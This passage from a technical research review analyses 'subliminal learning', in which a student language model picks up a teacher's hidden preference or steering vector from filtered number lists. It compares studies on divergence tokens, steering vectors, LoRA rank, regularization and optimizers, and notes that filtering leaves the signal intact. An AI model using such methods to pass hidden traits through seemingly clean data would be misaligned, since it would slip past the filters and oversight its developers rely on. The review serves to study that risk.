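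The other methods don't need comparison teachers. The best of them uses gradients to estimate how much training on each token would push a model towards naming the animal. For dogs in Qwen, training on the top tenth of tokens by this measure gave students as strong a preference as training on the full dataset. That tenth contained only 20% of the divergence tokens, twice what chance would give, but divergence tokens made up 60% of the top hundredth. When Weckbecker and colleagues excluded the divergence tokens and trained students on the most influential of the rest, the preference mostly failed to appear. OLMo was again the exception, so some of its signal seems to lie outside the divergence tokens.

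One possible reason is that the set of divergence tokens depends on which teachers are compared. If every animal-loving teacher writes 654 where a neutral model would write 645, comparing those teachers only with each other won't reveal the difference. Weckbecker and colleagues used teachers for only a few animals.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* suggests that divergence tokens and entanglement may be compatible explanations. The trait was a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift in students' answers to a quarter of its original size, which was within noise. Yet the geometry of entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly. The signal may enter the data where teachers disagree, while overlaps in the model's vocabulary may influence how well a student picks it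 up.

### How much does one list contain?

Very little, it seems. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each list $r$ by how much more probable the animal prompt makes it than a set of $K$ neutral prompts:

$$G(x,r)=\log P(r\mid s_{\text{animal}},x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r\mid s_k,x)$$

Here $x$ is the request and the $s$ terms are the system prompts. Because a list's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, tokens that are equally likely under every prompt add nothing to the score. A single list can score below zero, but the average score of a biased teacher's lists can't, because it equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ and are never negative.

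A list's score barely predicted the immediate effect of training on it. For owls, the correlation between the score and how far one update moved the student towards the preference was 0.09 in Qwen and 0.05 in Llama. When Liu and colleagues sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was above 0.8 in both models. The push from each list is weak but consistent, so it shows up only after training on many lists. The correlations above 0.8 are rough because they rest on only ten students per model, but the gap between 0.09 and 0.8 is too large to be an accident of sample size.

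This would also explain why Weckbecker and colleagues generally had less success removing whole lists than removing single tokens. If most lists contain one or two useful positions among many useless ones, no small set of lists carries the trait.

### Shuffled numbers and copied frequencies

A teacher's preference could affect how often it writes a number such as 417, or when it writes it, for example after a particular number or in reply to a particular request. Shuffling distinguishes these possibilities. The experimenter pools a teacher's numbers and redistributes them at random across its replies. Each number is as common as before, but its neighbours and the request above it are now random.

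Tang et al. report that shuffling the numbers removed most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, which led Cloud et al. and Schrodi et al. to conclude that the trait lies mostly in the structure of the sequences rather than in specific numbers.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Qwen. It tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists. The classifier ranked a random panda list above a random control list 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper infers that no specific number gives rise to the preference, but I don't think the result supports that. A dataset of 30,000 lists is large enough for 53% to be a real difference, and a student trains on thousands of lists, so a slight excess of some numbers could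 still matter.

Tang and colleagues' frequency test, in which lists that copy only the teacher's first-number frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, seems to contradict the shuffling experiments. Yet their lists, made by replacing the numbers in the untuned model's replies, contained even less information than shuffled ones. The interventions compare as follows:

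| Intervention | Rare tokens | Order and link to the request | Number frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only above a probability threshold | Removed | Partly kept | Changed |
| Always taking the likeliest token | Removed unless they come first | Kept where the top choice depends on them | Changed |
| Masking divergence tokens | Kept, except where masked | Visible to the student, but not trained on where masked | Changed among the tokens that count towards the loss |
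| Shuffling numbers across replies | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Drawing from first-number frequencies | Kept in proportion | Removed | Kept for first numbers only |

Tang and colleagues also tested whether it matters which numbers are common. They reassigned the frequencies among numbers of the same length, so that 582 might become as common as 417 had been. The lists were as repetitive as before but favoured different numbers. Transfer fell in all six comparisons, and in five it fell nearly to the control level, so the students weren't simply reacting to an uneven distribution.

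The percentages overstate the contrast with larger models, because the Pythia teachers hardly wrote lists. At the final checkpoint, the standard teachers averaged 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per reply, probably because their fine-tuning examples had taught them to stop after the animal's name. A reply with only one number has no order to disrupt. The artificial lists had about ten numbers, so each gave the student about ten draws from the informative number frequencies instead of one.

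For dogs in Pythia-160M, the ten-number lists kept 62% of the transfer. When Tang and colleagues cut each list to a single number, to match the real replies more closely, the lists kept 29%. For twelve teachers whose replies averaged between 1.5 and 5 numbers, the artificial lists kept only 11%. The finished Pythia-160M therefore behaves much more like the models in the shuffling experiments when the lists are longer.

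List length is only part of the explanation. At two somewhat earlier checkpoints, the same twelve recipes produced teachers whose frequencies kept about half of the transfer, even though those teachers wrote longer lists than the final ones. To see whether the teacher or the student causes such differences, Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from eight checkpoints. The share of transfer that survived ranged from 28% to 129% depending on the teacher's checkpoint, but only from 76% to 92% across student checkpoints from step 95,000 onwards. So the share depends mainly on how the teacher expresses its preference in numbers. Figures above 100% are possible because the artificial lists were longer.

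The strongest OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number per reply, yet their number frequencies carried much less of the trait. A one-number reply has no internal order, so the artificial lists probably mainly lost the link between the number and the request. The OLMo tests also used elephants and different training settings, so the model family alone can't be assumed to explain the gap.

### From location to channel

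Blank and colleagues point out that these experiments locate the signal but don't explain how it gets from teacher to student. Knowing where the signal is also doesn't show whether a student needs weights related to the teacher's to use it.

Any model can learn to write 417 more often, whatever its weights. But for this to increase its preference for dogs, something in the model must connect 417 with dogs. That connection could come from human writing or from an accident of one model's weights. The experiment with reassigned frequencies shows that such a connection exists in Pythia, but doesn't show where it came from.

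Entanglement is just as ambiguous. "087" could be linked to "owl" because their rows happen to overlap, or because the digits look a little like the word, as when people online spell words with numbers. Divergence tokens would include both a cat-loving model's extra nines and its meaningless 417s.

Training an unrelated student would help separate these cases. An experimenter could mark the divergence tokens in one teacher's lists, then train two students on them, one from the teacher's base model and one from another family with a compatible tokenizer. Each would also train on an equal number of other tokens, and each would need its own control. If the divergence tokens gave both students the preference, the signal in them couldn't depend on matching weights. If only the matched student gained it, that would favour the parameter-level account, provided the other student could learn the preference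 from another teacher's numbers. Pythia and OLMo would suit this test because weak transfer between them is already measurable.

Tang and colleagues trained only students from the same pretraining run as the teacher on the artificial lists. The frequency test would be even easier to interpret with an unrelated student. The lists contain almost nothing except which numbers are common, so a consistent gain would mean that two separately trained models associate the same numbers with the same animal. Lists with reassigned frequencies would be the natural control.

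Liu and colleagues have run something close to the experiment on divergence tokens. They had a student built on a different model from the teacher score the teacher's lists with its own probabilities, then trained it on the highest-scoring lists. The student should be best able to detect the preference in these lists, but transfer was still much weaker than between identical models. That counts against the idea that unrelated students fail only because the useful lists are mixed with too many useless ones. But the student scored whole lists, so a few tokens it could have used might still have been outweighed by the rest.

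## What does the trained student show about the channel?

Experiments find that much of what a student learns from number lists amounts to a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its activations. This is simpler than a changed set of preferences, and it explains how meaningless numbers can pass on a meaningful trait. Researchers disagree about whether this finding also holds when the teacher got its trait from a system prompt, which is the standard case.

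### One vector in the teacher, one in the student

At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer reads and adds to. Blank and colleagues recorded this state while models read requests for numbers. They took it at the marker that opens the model's reply, just before the first number. Let $h_0$ be the state of the untrained model, $h_S$ that of the student, and $x$ a request. The two vectors are

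$$v_T=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_0(s_{\text{cat}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

$$v_S=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

The teacher's vector $v_T$ is the average change that the cat-loving system prompt makes. The student's vector $v_S$ is the average change that training makes, measured with a neutral prompt before and after training.

The student never sees the cat prompt, so nothing in the procedure forces its vector to match the teacher's vector, $v_T$. Yet the cosine between them rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For a student of a neutral teacher, the cosine with the same $v_T$ stayed at about 0.1. Part of the similarity could come from an effect all such prompts share, like making the model more enthusiastic. When Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over several traits, each student's vector still resembled its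 own teacher's and was typically unrelated to the other teachers' vectors.

### Taking the vectors out and putting them in

A resemblance could be a by-product, so Blank and colleagues tested the effects of removing and adding $v_T$. They first removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers under the cat prompt. Students trained on these lists acquired almost none of the preference. They then dropped the prompt and added $v_T$ to the untrained model's activations while it wrote numbers. Students trained on these lists did acquire the preference, and in runs with several fine-tuning settings they named cats about twenty times as often as the untrained model.

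For the student, they undid only the part of the change that lies along its vector. With $\hat v$ as $v_S$ scaled to length one, the corrected state is

$$h_S-\left(\hat v\cdot(h_S-h_0)\right)\hat v$$

This removed more than half of the preference, and adding $v_S$ to the untrained model produced much of it without any training. The results were similar for a teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats. Its students had a weaker preference, naming cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes. Removing the student's vector eliminated over 80% of that preference, and adding the vector to the untrained model recovered 58%.

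"A single vector" is a slightly generous description, because the experimenters chose the layer and strength separately for each test. They generated the steered Qwen data by adding $v_T$ at layer 23 with three times its natural strength, but for the removal test they took the direction from layer 20 and removed it at every layer. The untrained model predicts a cat-loving teacher's numbers better when it sees the cat prompt. Adding the vector at its most natural position, the marker before the reply, produced 32% of that improvement, so the prompt evidently has other effects too.

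These interventions provide limited evidence about the channel, because both the meaning account and the shared-parameter account predict that transfer stops. For example, if a cat-loving model writes more nines because cats have nine lives, removing its internal representation of cats should also remove the extra nines.

### Vectors that mean nothing

In the more telling experiment, Blank and colleagues steered teachers with vectors that had no chosen meaning, either random directions or features picked at random from a published catalogue of directions in Qwen's activations. They generated 100,000 number lists for each vector and trained students on them for ten passes. The students still learned the vectors, and the cosine between each student's change and its teacher's vector passed 0.5 within 1,000 steps.

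They ran the same test with vectors for styles, such as talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare. The students again trained only on numbers, and how strongly they took on a style roughly matched how well its vector could produce that style in the untrained model. The vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang produced the style less than 20% of the time even in the steered teacher. The students learned those vectors too, but their behaviour hardly changed.

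A simplified model shows why the meaning of the vector doesn't matter. Suppose adding $v$ changes the logits of the numbers by $Nv$ and those of the animal names by $Av$, where $N$ and $A$ are fixed matrices belonging to this model. A student that learns a vector of its own to match the number logits is then in the same position as a student with matched weights. Its first move is

$$u=\eta N^\top Nv$$

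which, as before, can't point away from $v$, whether or not $v$ means anything. The animal names play no part in the training, but as $u$ approaches $v$, their logits change by nearly $Av$. If $v$ is the cat vector, the student now likes cats.

That is how Blank and colleagues explain how meaningless data can pass on a meaningful trait. Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves the vector's side effects on the numbers, such as a few extra 417s. Training a student with the same $N$ on those numbers can recover the vector, which also makes the student talk about cats.

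Random vectors are good evidence for this, since people have never written anything that links a random direction in Qwen to particular numbers. Associations such as nine lives could still contribute when the vector does have a meaning. The account also doesn't extend to small image networks, which inherit something other than a steering vector from their teachers. In the digit-recognition task, Blank and colleagues let the student change only its bias terms, the nearest equivalent to adding a vector, and its accuracy stayed near chance.

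### Which animals transfer

If students learn the teacher's vector, a trait should transfer only if that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this on sixteen animals in Qwen. They measured how often the untrained model named each animal with the teacher's vector added, and how often a trained student named it. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. Adding the vector never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these four transferred to the student.

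The pattern was similar in Llama and OLMo. A strong enough vector makes a model answer "cat" to everything, so for those models the researchers counted only steering strengths at which the model named the animal in under 10% of answers to questions such as which animal it likes least.

Tang and colleagues found the same association in Pythia-160M, where teachers whose vectors steered well also had students that acquired more of the preference. The researchers had fine-tuned the teachers with varied settings, so some preferred the animal much more than others. Once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference, they could no longer detect any link between steering and transfer. Asking the teacher for its favourite animal predicts transfer about as well as steering does and takes less work.

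This weakens the correlation as evidence for the vector account, but not the evidence from the interventions. A stronger preference could produce both a more effective vector and more informative numbers. Alternatively, the vector may be how the preference gets into the numbers, in which case controlling for the preference removes the differences that would show the vector's role. The two studies also made different comparisons. Blank and colleagues compared different animals under one prompt wording, and a vector's failure to produce "giraffe" may reflect how the model represents giraffes, which Tang and colleagues' adjustment wasn't designed to test.

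### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

Hadley and Gultepe made two kinds of teacher for each animal, one with a system prompt and one with a steering vector added at a single middle layer, and compared their students.

The change in the steered teacher's student closely matched the steering vector, and the match peaked sharply at the layer where the experimenters had added the vector. For cats in Gemma, the words this change promoted most were all forms of "cat". The prompted teacher's student had no such peak, even though its preference was about as strong or stronger. Its change promoted mostly unrelated words, though the list for cats in Gemma included "adorable", "foxes" and "fox".

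The student trained on the prompted teacher's numbers might have learned some other vector. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained only one vector, placed after layer 14 in Gemma or layer 21 in Llama. Training it on the steered teacher's numbers produced a stronger preference than ordinary fine-tuning did, but training it on the prompted teacher's numbers produced no reliable preference. They conclude that one vector can't imitate a system prompt, because the prompt changes every layer as well as the model's attention.

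| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Source of the reference vector | The trait prompt's effect on requests for numbers | "Tell me about cats", minus the average for 55 animals |
| Where they measured the student's change | In the prompt, up to the marker before the reply | In the reply, averaged over the numbers |
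| Number lists | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Passes for students of prompted teachers | 2 | 3 in Gemma, 2 in Llama |
| LoRA scale $\alpha$, at rank 8 | 32 | 8 |

The second and third rows could explain much of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe used the same vector for steering and as the reference, so a steered student would be expected to match it. The prompted teacher was not steered with that vector. Its prompt may shift the model in a different direction when it writes numbers, and a student could copy that direction accurately but still score low on their comparison.

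The position of the measurement matters because the teacher attends to the earlier system prompt while writing numbers. A student could imitate this by changing its state at the fixed markers around each request, which later tokens could then attend to. The change would then be large where Blank and colleagues measured it and faint where Hadley and Gultepe did. This fits the Qwen student described earlier that mostly lost its preference for wolves when tested without the standard system prompt. The two teams' gradient results differ in the same way. Blank and colleagues found that training on a prompted teacher's numbers pushes the state before the reply towards the teacher's vector. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradient over the numbers themselves and could recover the animal only from steered data.

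This explanation fits the failed attempt to train a vector less well. One middle layer may be too few, since Blank and colleagues' listed settings for Qwen add the student's vector at every layer. Gemma and Llama may also differ from Qwen, although Blank and colleagues found that vectors worked in Llama when the students had trained on paraphrases. Measuring the same students in both ways would resolve most of these uncertainties and take little compute.

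The results from Hadley and Gultepe's steered students matter more to the question of channels than the disagreement does. The numbers in their experiment carried enough information to identify the layer where the vector was added. An association in human writing, like the one between cats and nine, couldn't carry that information, and only a student whose internals closely resemble the teacher's could use it.

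### Do lions and tigers leave similar traces?

Hadley and Gultepe think of the teacher as something like a random network that turns each prompt into an arbitrary shift in the numbers, so a prompt about lions and one about tigers need not produce similar data. Their main evidence for this view is their weight-noise experiment. Zhao and Zhong provide a test of it, because they compared thirty teachers at a time in each of three categories (colours, animals and cities).

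The researchers sorted each category into six groups, such as hues for colours and regions for cities, and tested whether students shifted more towards answers in the same group as the teacher's trait. They did in all thirty combinations of model, category and kind of training data, even when the researchers excluded the trait itself. This shift could leave the trait with almost no probability. The student of a teacher that preferred vermilion gave scarlet 83% of the probability it assigned to the thirty colours, red 17% and vermilion about 0.001%. In 508 of 900 cases, at least one other answer in the group gained more than the teacher's trait.

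Related traits also shifted the numbers in similar ways, as the correlations of 0.63 for colours and 0.36 for animals suggested. Those correlations are somewhat inflated because they include each trait's comparison with itself, where the data are perfectly similar by definition. Removing these comparisons lowered the correlation for colours to 0.50. In a version of the test that used Python code instead of numbers, it lowered the correlation for animals from 0.34 to 0.16. The remaining similarity counts against a completely arbitrary mapping, though Hadley and Gultepe claimed only that similarity isn't guaranteed.

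But similar data don't need meaningful numbers. Suppose the lion and tiger prompts move the model's state by $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the shifts in the logits of 100 numbers are $Nd_1$ and $Nd_2$, where $N$ is filled with random values. The similarity of the shifts depends on

$$(Nd_1)\cdot(Nd_2)=d_1^\top N^\top N d_2$$

and $N^\top N$ is on average a multiple of the identity matrix. If the two movements have a cosine of 0.6, the two shifts will also have a cosine of about 0.6, usually within 0.1. The model knows that lions resemble tigers, and the resemblance survives being turned into numbers by accident. A deep enough random network could scramble it, as Hadley and Gultepe argue, but the step from a model's final state to its logits is nearly this simple. Clusters in the data are therefore compatible with the parameter-level account.

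### Clusters in the data or in the student?

The clusters in students' answers could come from the data, if teachers that prefer emerald and teachers that prefer green write similar lists. They could also come from the student, if it correctly picks up "emerald" from the data but its own concept of emerald is so close to green that both answers become more likely.

Zhao and Zhong made a measurement that doesn't use the training data. They took the change that the emerald prompt makes when a model is about to write numbers, added it at reduced strength to an untrained model, and asked that model for its favourite colour. The answers this made more likely correlated with those that became more likely in trained students (0.80 for colours and 0.48 for animals), more strongly than dataset similarity did. So the model's own concepts can produce much of the clustering without training on numbers.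 Dataset similarity is also symmetric, so it can't explain why vermilion turns into red more readily than red turns into vermilion.

Two other results suggest that the student itself affects what transfers. First, when teachers wrote arbitrary symbols instead of numbers, and students trained on the full probabilities, the pattern of transfer between groups stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.76 for cities, 0.96 for animals and 0.77 for colours. The link between emerald and green, for example, therefore doesn't depend on particular numbers. Second, in students of the teacher that preferred vermilion, four shades of red rose together for the first 50 steps, and then red and scarlet rose above vermilion. The dataset was the same throughout, so the student's own state must have influenced which shade ended up highest.

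These results don't completely separate the two sources, because every student shared its teacher's base model and the same concepts shaped both the numbers and the answers. Zhao and Zhong also trained only one student per condition. Five model families showed broadly similar patterns between groups but agreed poorly on individual pairs of traits, with median correlations of 0.32 for cities, 0.30 for colours and 0.13 for animals. One would expect this if all five had learned from people that emerald is a green but differed in the details. A sharper test would remove from the emerald lists any shift they share with the green lists. If "green" still rose, the student's concepts would have to be responsible.

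### Searching for a prompt that explains the data

SALVE, the prompt search from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, also works on number lists. If the teacher had the prompt $s^*$, the expected loss under another prompt $s$ is

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[H\left(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\right)\right]$$

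The first term is the randomness of the teacher's output and doesn't depend on $s$. The second is never negative and is zero when $s=s^*$. So with unlimited, unfiltered data, no prompt fits better than the teacher's.

Trying every possible prompt is hopeless, so SALVE works in stages:

1. It trains 128 artificial token vectors, placed where the system prompt would go, to predict the dataset.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put those vectors into words.
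3. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the four versions under which the data are most probable.

The table shows averages for Qwen's number lists, with four animals and five searches each.

| System prompt | Loss on the numbers | Prompts that name the animal | Answers that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | | 98% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
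| Found by GBDA, a gradient-based search | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| None | 0.523 | | 4% |

One prompt found for the cat data describes an enthusiastic assistant with a profound love of cats, so the lists identify the trait, at least to the model that wrote them. The prompts in the third row are gibberish. They achieve about 63% of the possible improvement in predicting the numbers but hardly change the model's favourite animal, so a prompt can fit the numbers with little effect on the model's preference. SALVE finds readable explanations partly because it searches only those the model itself can put into words.

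Success therefore doesn't show that the numbers carry the kind of meaning that the meaning-level channel requires. The same model wrote the lists and ran the search, so it could be decoding accidental patterns of its own. The experiments include one attempt by a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples from the lists, proposed prompts and received scores for them over many rounds. It never named the animal, and its prompts fitted the numbers worse than no prompt at all. This is only modest evidence against a readable signal, because a model that reads some examples may miss what a model trained on 10,000 would learn.

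Transfer can fail even when the trait can be identified from the data. SALVE identified the animal even from Llama's lists, which had taught Llama students almost nothing. The same students acquired preferences when the researchers appended 16 arbitrary tokens to their system prompt or trained only the input token vectors. Hadley and Gultepe had already achieved nearly complete transfer in one of these Llama models with 30,000 lists and different settings.

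A failed search is ambiguous too. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a prompt. In roughly a third of those runs, it tested a prompt that named the animal but kept another that fitted better. There may be no prompt that reproduces a vector's effect exactly. Across these results and Hadley and Gultepe's, learned vectors recover steered teachers best and learned prompts recover prompted ones best. This supports Hadley and Gultepe's view that the numbers reflect how the teacher was changed as well as the teacher's preferences.

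Separating the channels would require running the search on the same number lists with a model from another family. If the search reliably identified the animal from these lists but not from a neutral teacher's lists, the numbers would have to contain information that unrelated models can use. That has already worked for preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, but those are ordinary prose. With number lists, the search would more likely fail, and a failure would be informative only if the same outside model could recover traits from its own lists.

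## Could the training method produce these results?

The training method could produce only some of these results. It can't by itself create a difference between a student and a control trained in the same way. But it can hide a trait that would otherwise pass, and much of the evidence about the channel consists of transfer that failed to appear. When a preference doesn't pass after the teacher's data is reworded, or doesn't reach a student from another model family, the signal may have depended on the teacher's wording or weights, or the learning rate may not have suited the new data or the new student.

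### Why LoRA rank seemed to matter so much

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on number lists at many LoRA ranks, all with the same learning rate. The table shows how often the students named their teacher's preferred animal.

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
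| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 35.3% | 71.9% | 29.3% |

Each preference rises with LoRA rank and then falls, but different animals peak at different ranks. A researcher who tested only rank 128 would conclude that the preference for eagles transfers strongly and the preference for cats doesn't transfer at all. The exact peaks are uncertain, since the paper's main plot shows eagles, owls and wolves all peaking at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights directly, the preferences disappeared. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

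The weak point is the shared learning rate. They set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, so the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ is always 1 and the LoRA addition is a plain sum of $r$ terms:

$$BA=\sum_{i=1}^{r}b_ia_i^\top$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i$ is a row of $A$. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves every entry by roughly the same amount per step, whatever the rank. If the terms change the model in similar directions, a rank-64 addition can change it up to 64 times as much in one step as a rank-1 addition. A learning rate that suits rank 64 is therefore probably too low for rank 1.

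*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reproduces the rise and fall at the original learning rate, but the rise disappears when it tunes the learning rate separately at each rank. A rank-1 student trained on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher named cats in 87% of answers, and this share fell steadily as rank increased. A fully fine-tuned student named cats in 3%. Preferences for owls, dogs and dolphins also declined with rank, although Nief and colleagues had found no transfer for dolphins at any rank.

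### More lists and stronger penalties

Tuning the learning rate explains the rise but not the fall, which depends largely on how many different lists the student trains on. With 10,000 lists, students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the cat preference. With 500,000, students at every rank tested acquired it strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. Under full fine-tuning, the dog preference appeared only with a million lists.

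Repeating a small dataset doesn't have the same effect as using more distinct examples. The researchers trained students for 40 passes over 10,000 lists, or 400,000 examples in total. Within a few passes, the students could reproduce their training lists but had stopped improving on new ones. Their preference for cats kept growing slowly, but at the higher ranks it stayed weaker than in students trained for two passes over 25,800 lists, or about 52,000 examples in total.

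The researchers see a larger dataset as a form of regularization, meaning anything that limits how freely a model can fit its training data. A student can fit the lists by memorising them, which takes a separate adjustment for each new list, or by making one change towards the teacher's state that helps a little with all of them. Adding more lists makes only memorising harder.

If that is right, penalising large changes should help high-rank students too. The researchers tested two standard penalties with strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$. After each training step, the L2 penalty shrinks every entry $\theta$ of $A$ and $B$ in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks each by a fixed amount and stops at zero:

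$$\text{L2: }\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta\qquad\text{L1: }\theta\leftarrow\text{sign}(\theta)\max(|\theta|-\eta\lambda,\,0)$$

The table gives results for students trained on 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The last column shows the share of the weight change's squared size that lies in its largest single direction.

| Rank | Penalty | Transfer | Share in the largest direction |
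|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 62% | 44% |
| 128 | None | 0% | 15% |
| 128 | L1 | 80% | 37% |
| 128 | L2 | 78% | 87% |
| 256 | L1 | 71% | 24% |
| 256 | L2 | 79% | 83% |

Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap between 0% and about 80% is far too large to be noise. The L2 penalty reduces the student's change to little more than one direction. With L1 at rank 128, the change stays spread out, but the largest direction alone still produces 71% transfer. Both results fit the evidence that much of what students learn amounts to a steering vector.

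Low ranks aren't best for every trait. The researchers repeated Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, in which a teacher answers in French when a question contains a woman's name. This habit passed best at ranks 3 to 8. It didn't pass under full fine-tuning at any learning rate tested, even though those students matched the teacher's number probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. Skill at counting letters passed about equally well at ranks 1 to 128, and full fine-tuning gave about half the gain. Each test used only one teacher, so the best rank may depend on how that teacher acquired the trait.

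### The same pattern in prose

Sensitivity to rank does not by itself favour the parameter-level account, even though one might expect a shared association to be easy to learn under any settings. Filtered prose, which is among the best evidence for the meaning-level channel, shows a similar sensitivity. When the researchers trained Gemma students on answers from a teacher with a hidden fondness for Catholicism, transfer was 54% at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% under full fine-tuning. An L2 penalty raised the rank-256 figure to 52%.

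At least part of this transfer seems to pass through meaning. About one answer in two hundred contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". When the researchers generated new answers from the same teacher and filtered them with a stricter judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often.

Regularization also affects how strongly traits transfer through preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection. In training on such pairs, a setting, $\beta$, controls how strongly the student is held to its original behaviour. With pairs from one public collection, students barely acquired a preference for owls at $\beta=0.02$. Transfer was stronger at 0.16 than at 0.04, but some or all of that gain was lost at 0.64. A trait's dependence on rank or regularization is therefore little evidence of whether it passes through meaning or through shared parameters.

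### Does transfer need an adaptive optimizer?

Researchers also disagree about the optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient $g_i$, while Adam also divides by the gradient's typical size:

$$\text{SGD: }\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta g_i\qquad\text{Adam: }\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

Here $m_i$ and $v_i$ are running averages of $g_i$ and $g_i^2$, and the formula omits small corrections. If one parameter's gradients are a hundred times as large as the others', SGD moves it a hundred times as far, so a learning rate low enough to keep it stable barely changes the others. Adam moves all the parameters by similar amounts.

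Blank and colleagues argue that language models need an adaptive optimizer such as Adam to acquire the teacher's preference. They think that under SGD, the large gradients of a small fraction of the LoRA parameters drown out the slight but consistent push towards the teacher's steering vector. Their SGD students didn't acquire the preference, even with a learning rate that gave them about the same final training loss as the Adam students.

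In a further test, the researchers froze the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients and used the same step size for all the others, and the preference returned. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it also means that adaptive steps aren't necessary once those parameters are frozen.

Several other experiments found transfer with ordinary SGD. Nief and colleagues report that it worked about as well as Adam in Qwen, though Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with the same settings. Tang and colleagues compared the two optimizers in Pythia-160M with 10,000 lists and 20 passes, and tried a range of learning rates for each:

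| What the student trains | Adam | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| A rank-8 LoRA addition | Transfer | Transfer at least as strong, at a learning rate several hundred times higher |
| All the weights | No transfer at any of eight learning rates | Transfer, but weaker than with LoRA |

At one learning rate, full fine-tuning with Adam damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text at least as much as successful SGD training did, but still produced no preference. Its failure therefore wasn't due to a lack of change in the model.

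The amount of data may explain much of the conflict. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, rank-8 Qwen students trained with SGD acquired the cat preference after 4,500 steps on 100,000 different lists. When 10,000 lists were repeated over the same number of steps, students acquired it with Adam but not with SGD. SGD also needed a learning rate of 3, compared with 0.0002 for Adam. Blank and colleagues' failure with 10,000 lists fits this pattern, but Nief and colleagues' success with the same number doesn't.

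*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) used a stronger signal. The researchers trained a steering vector to make a model give a chosen answer, then added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on 10,000 of these lists acquired the trait with full fine-tuning, and also with plain SGD after a search for suitable settings. So neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary, although both can make a weak signal much easier to detect.

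The mathematical argument about shared weights does not guarantee the effect for Adam, yet Adam often works better in language models. This fits slightly awkwardly with the argument but does not contradict it, because the argument does not predict the size of the effect.

### The prompt at test time

The test can also miss a preference that a student has. Nief and colleagues trained students with Qwen's standard system prompt, which describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Removing that prompt at test time cut the rank-32 wolf student's rate from 50.4% to 12.9%, and replacing it with one that called the model ChatGPT cut the rate to 19.9%.

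The 12.9% may be Qwen's usual rate of wolf answers without a system prompt rather than a result of transfer. Without a system prompt, the rate stayed between 10.7% and 13.1% from rank 2 to rank 256, while with the standard prompt it varied from 1.0% to 50.4%. Testing a control student with each prompt would settle this.

The training prompt also matters, and its effect varies by animal. Wolf students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers, while cat students trained and tested the same way named cats in at most 1.3%.

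To find the source of the dependence, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. The student kept most of the preference when the addition was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, but very little when it was active everywhere else. The student seems to have learned to change its internal state when it reads "Qwen", which then affects how it processes later tokens. Some preferences passed even with an empty system prompt. In those cases, the formatting markers around each message played the same role as "Qwen", and removing them from both training and testing eliminated the transfer.

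However, an exact match between training and test conditions doesn't always produce the strongest effect. Owl students trained at rank 8 with the standard system prompt named owls in 10.9% of answers when tested with that same system prompt, and in 46.0% when the same words appeared at the start of the user's message instead.

Comparing model families is harder because each family has its own message format and often its own default prompt. Testing every student with the same prompt can hide a preference in students that trained with a different one.

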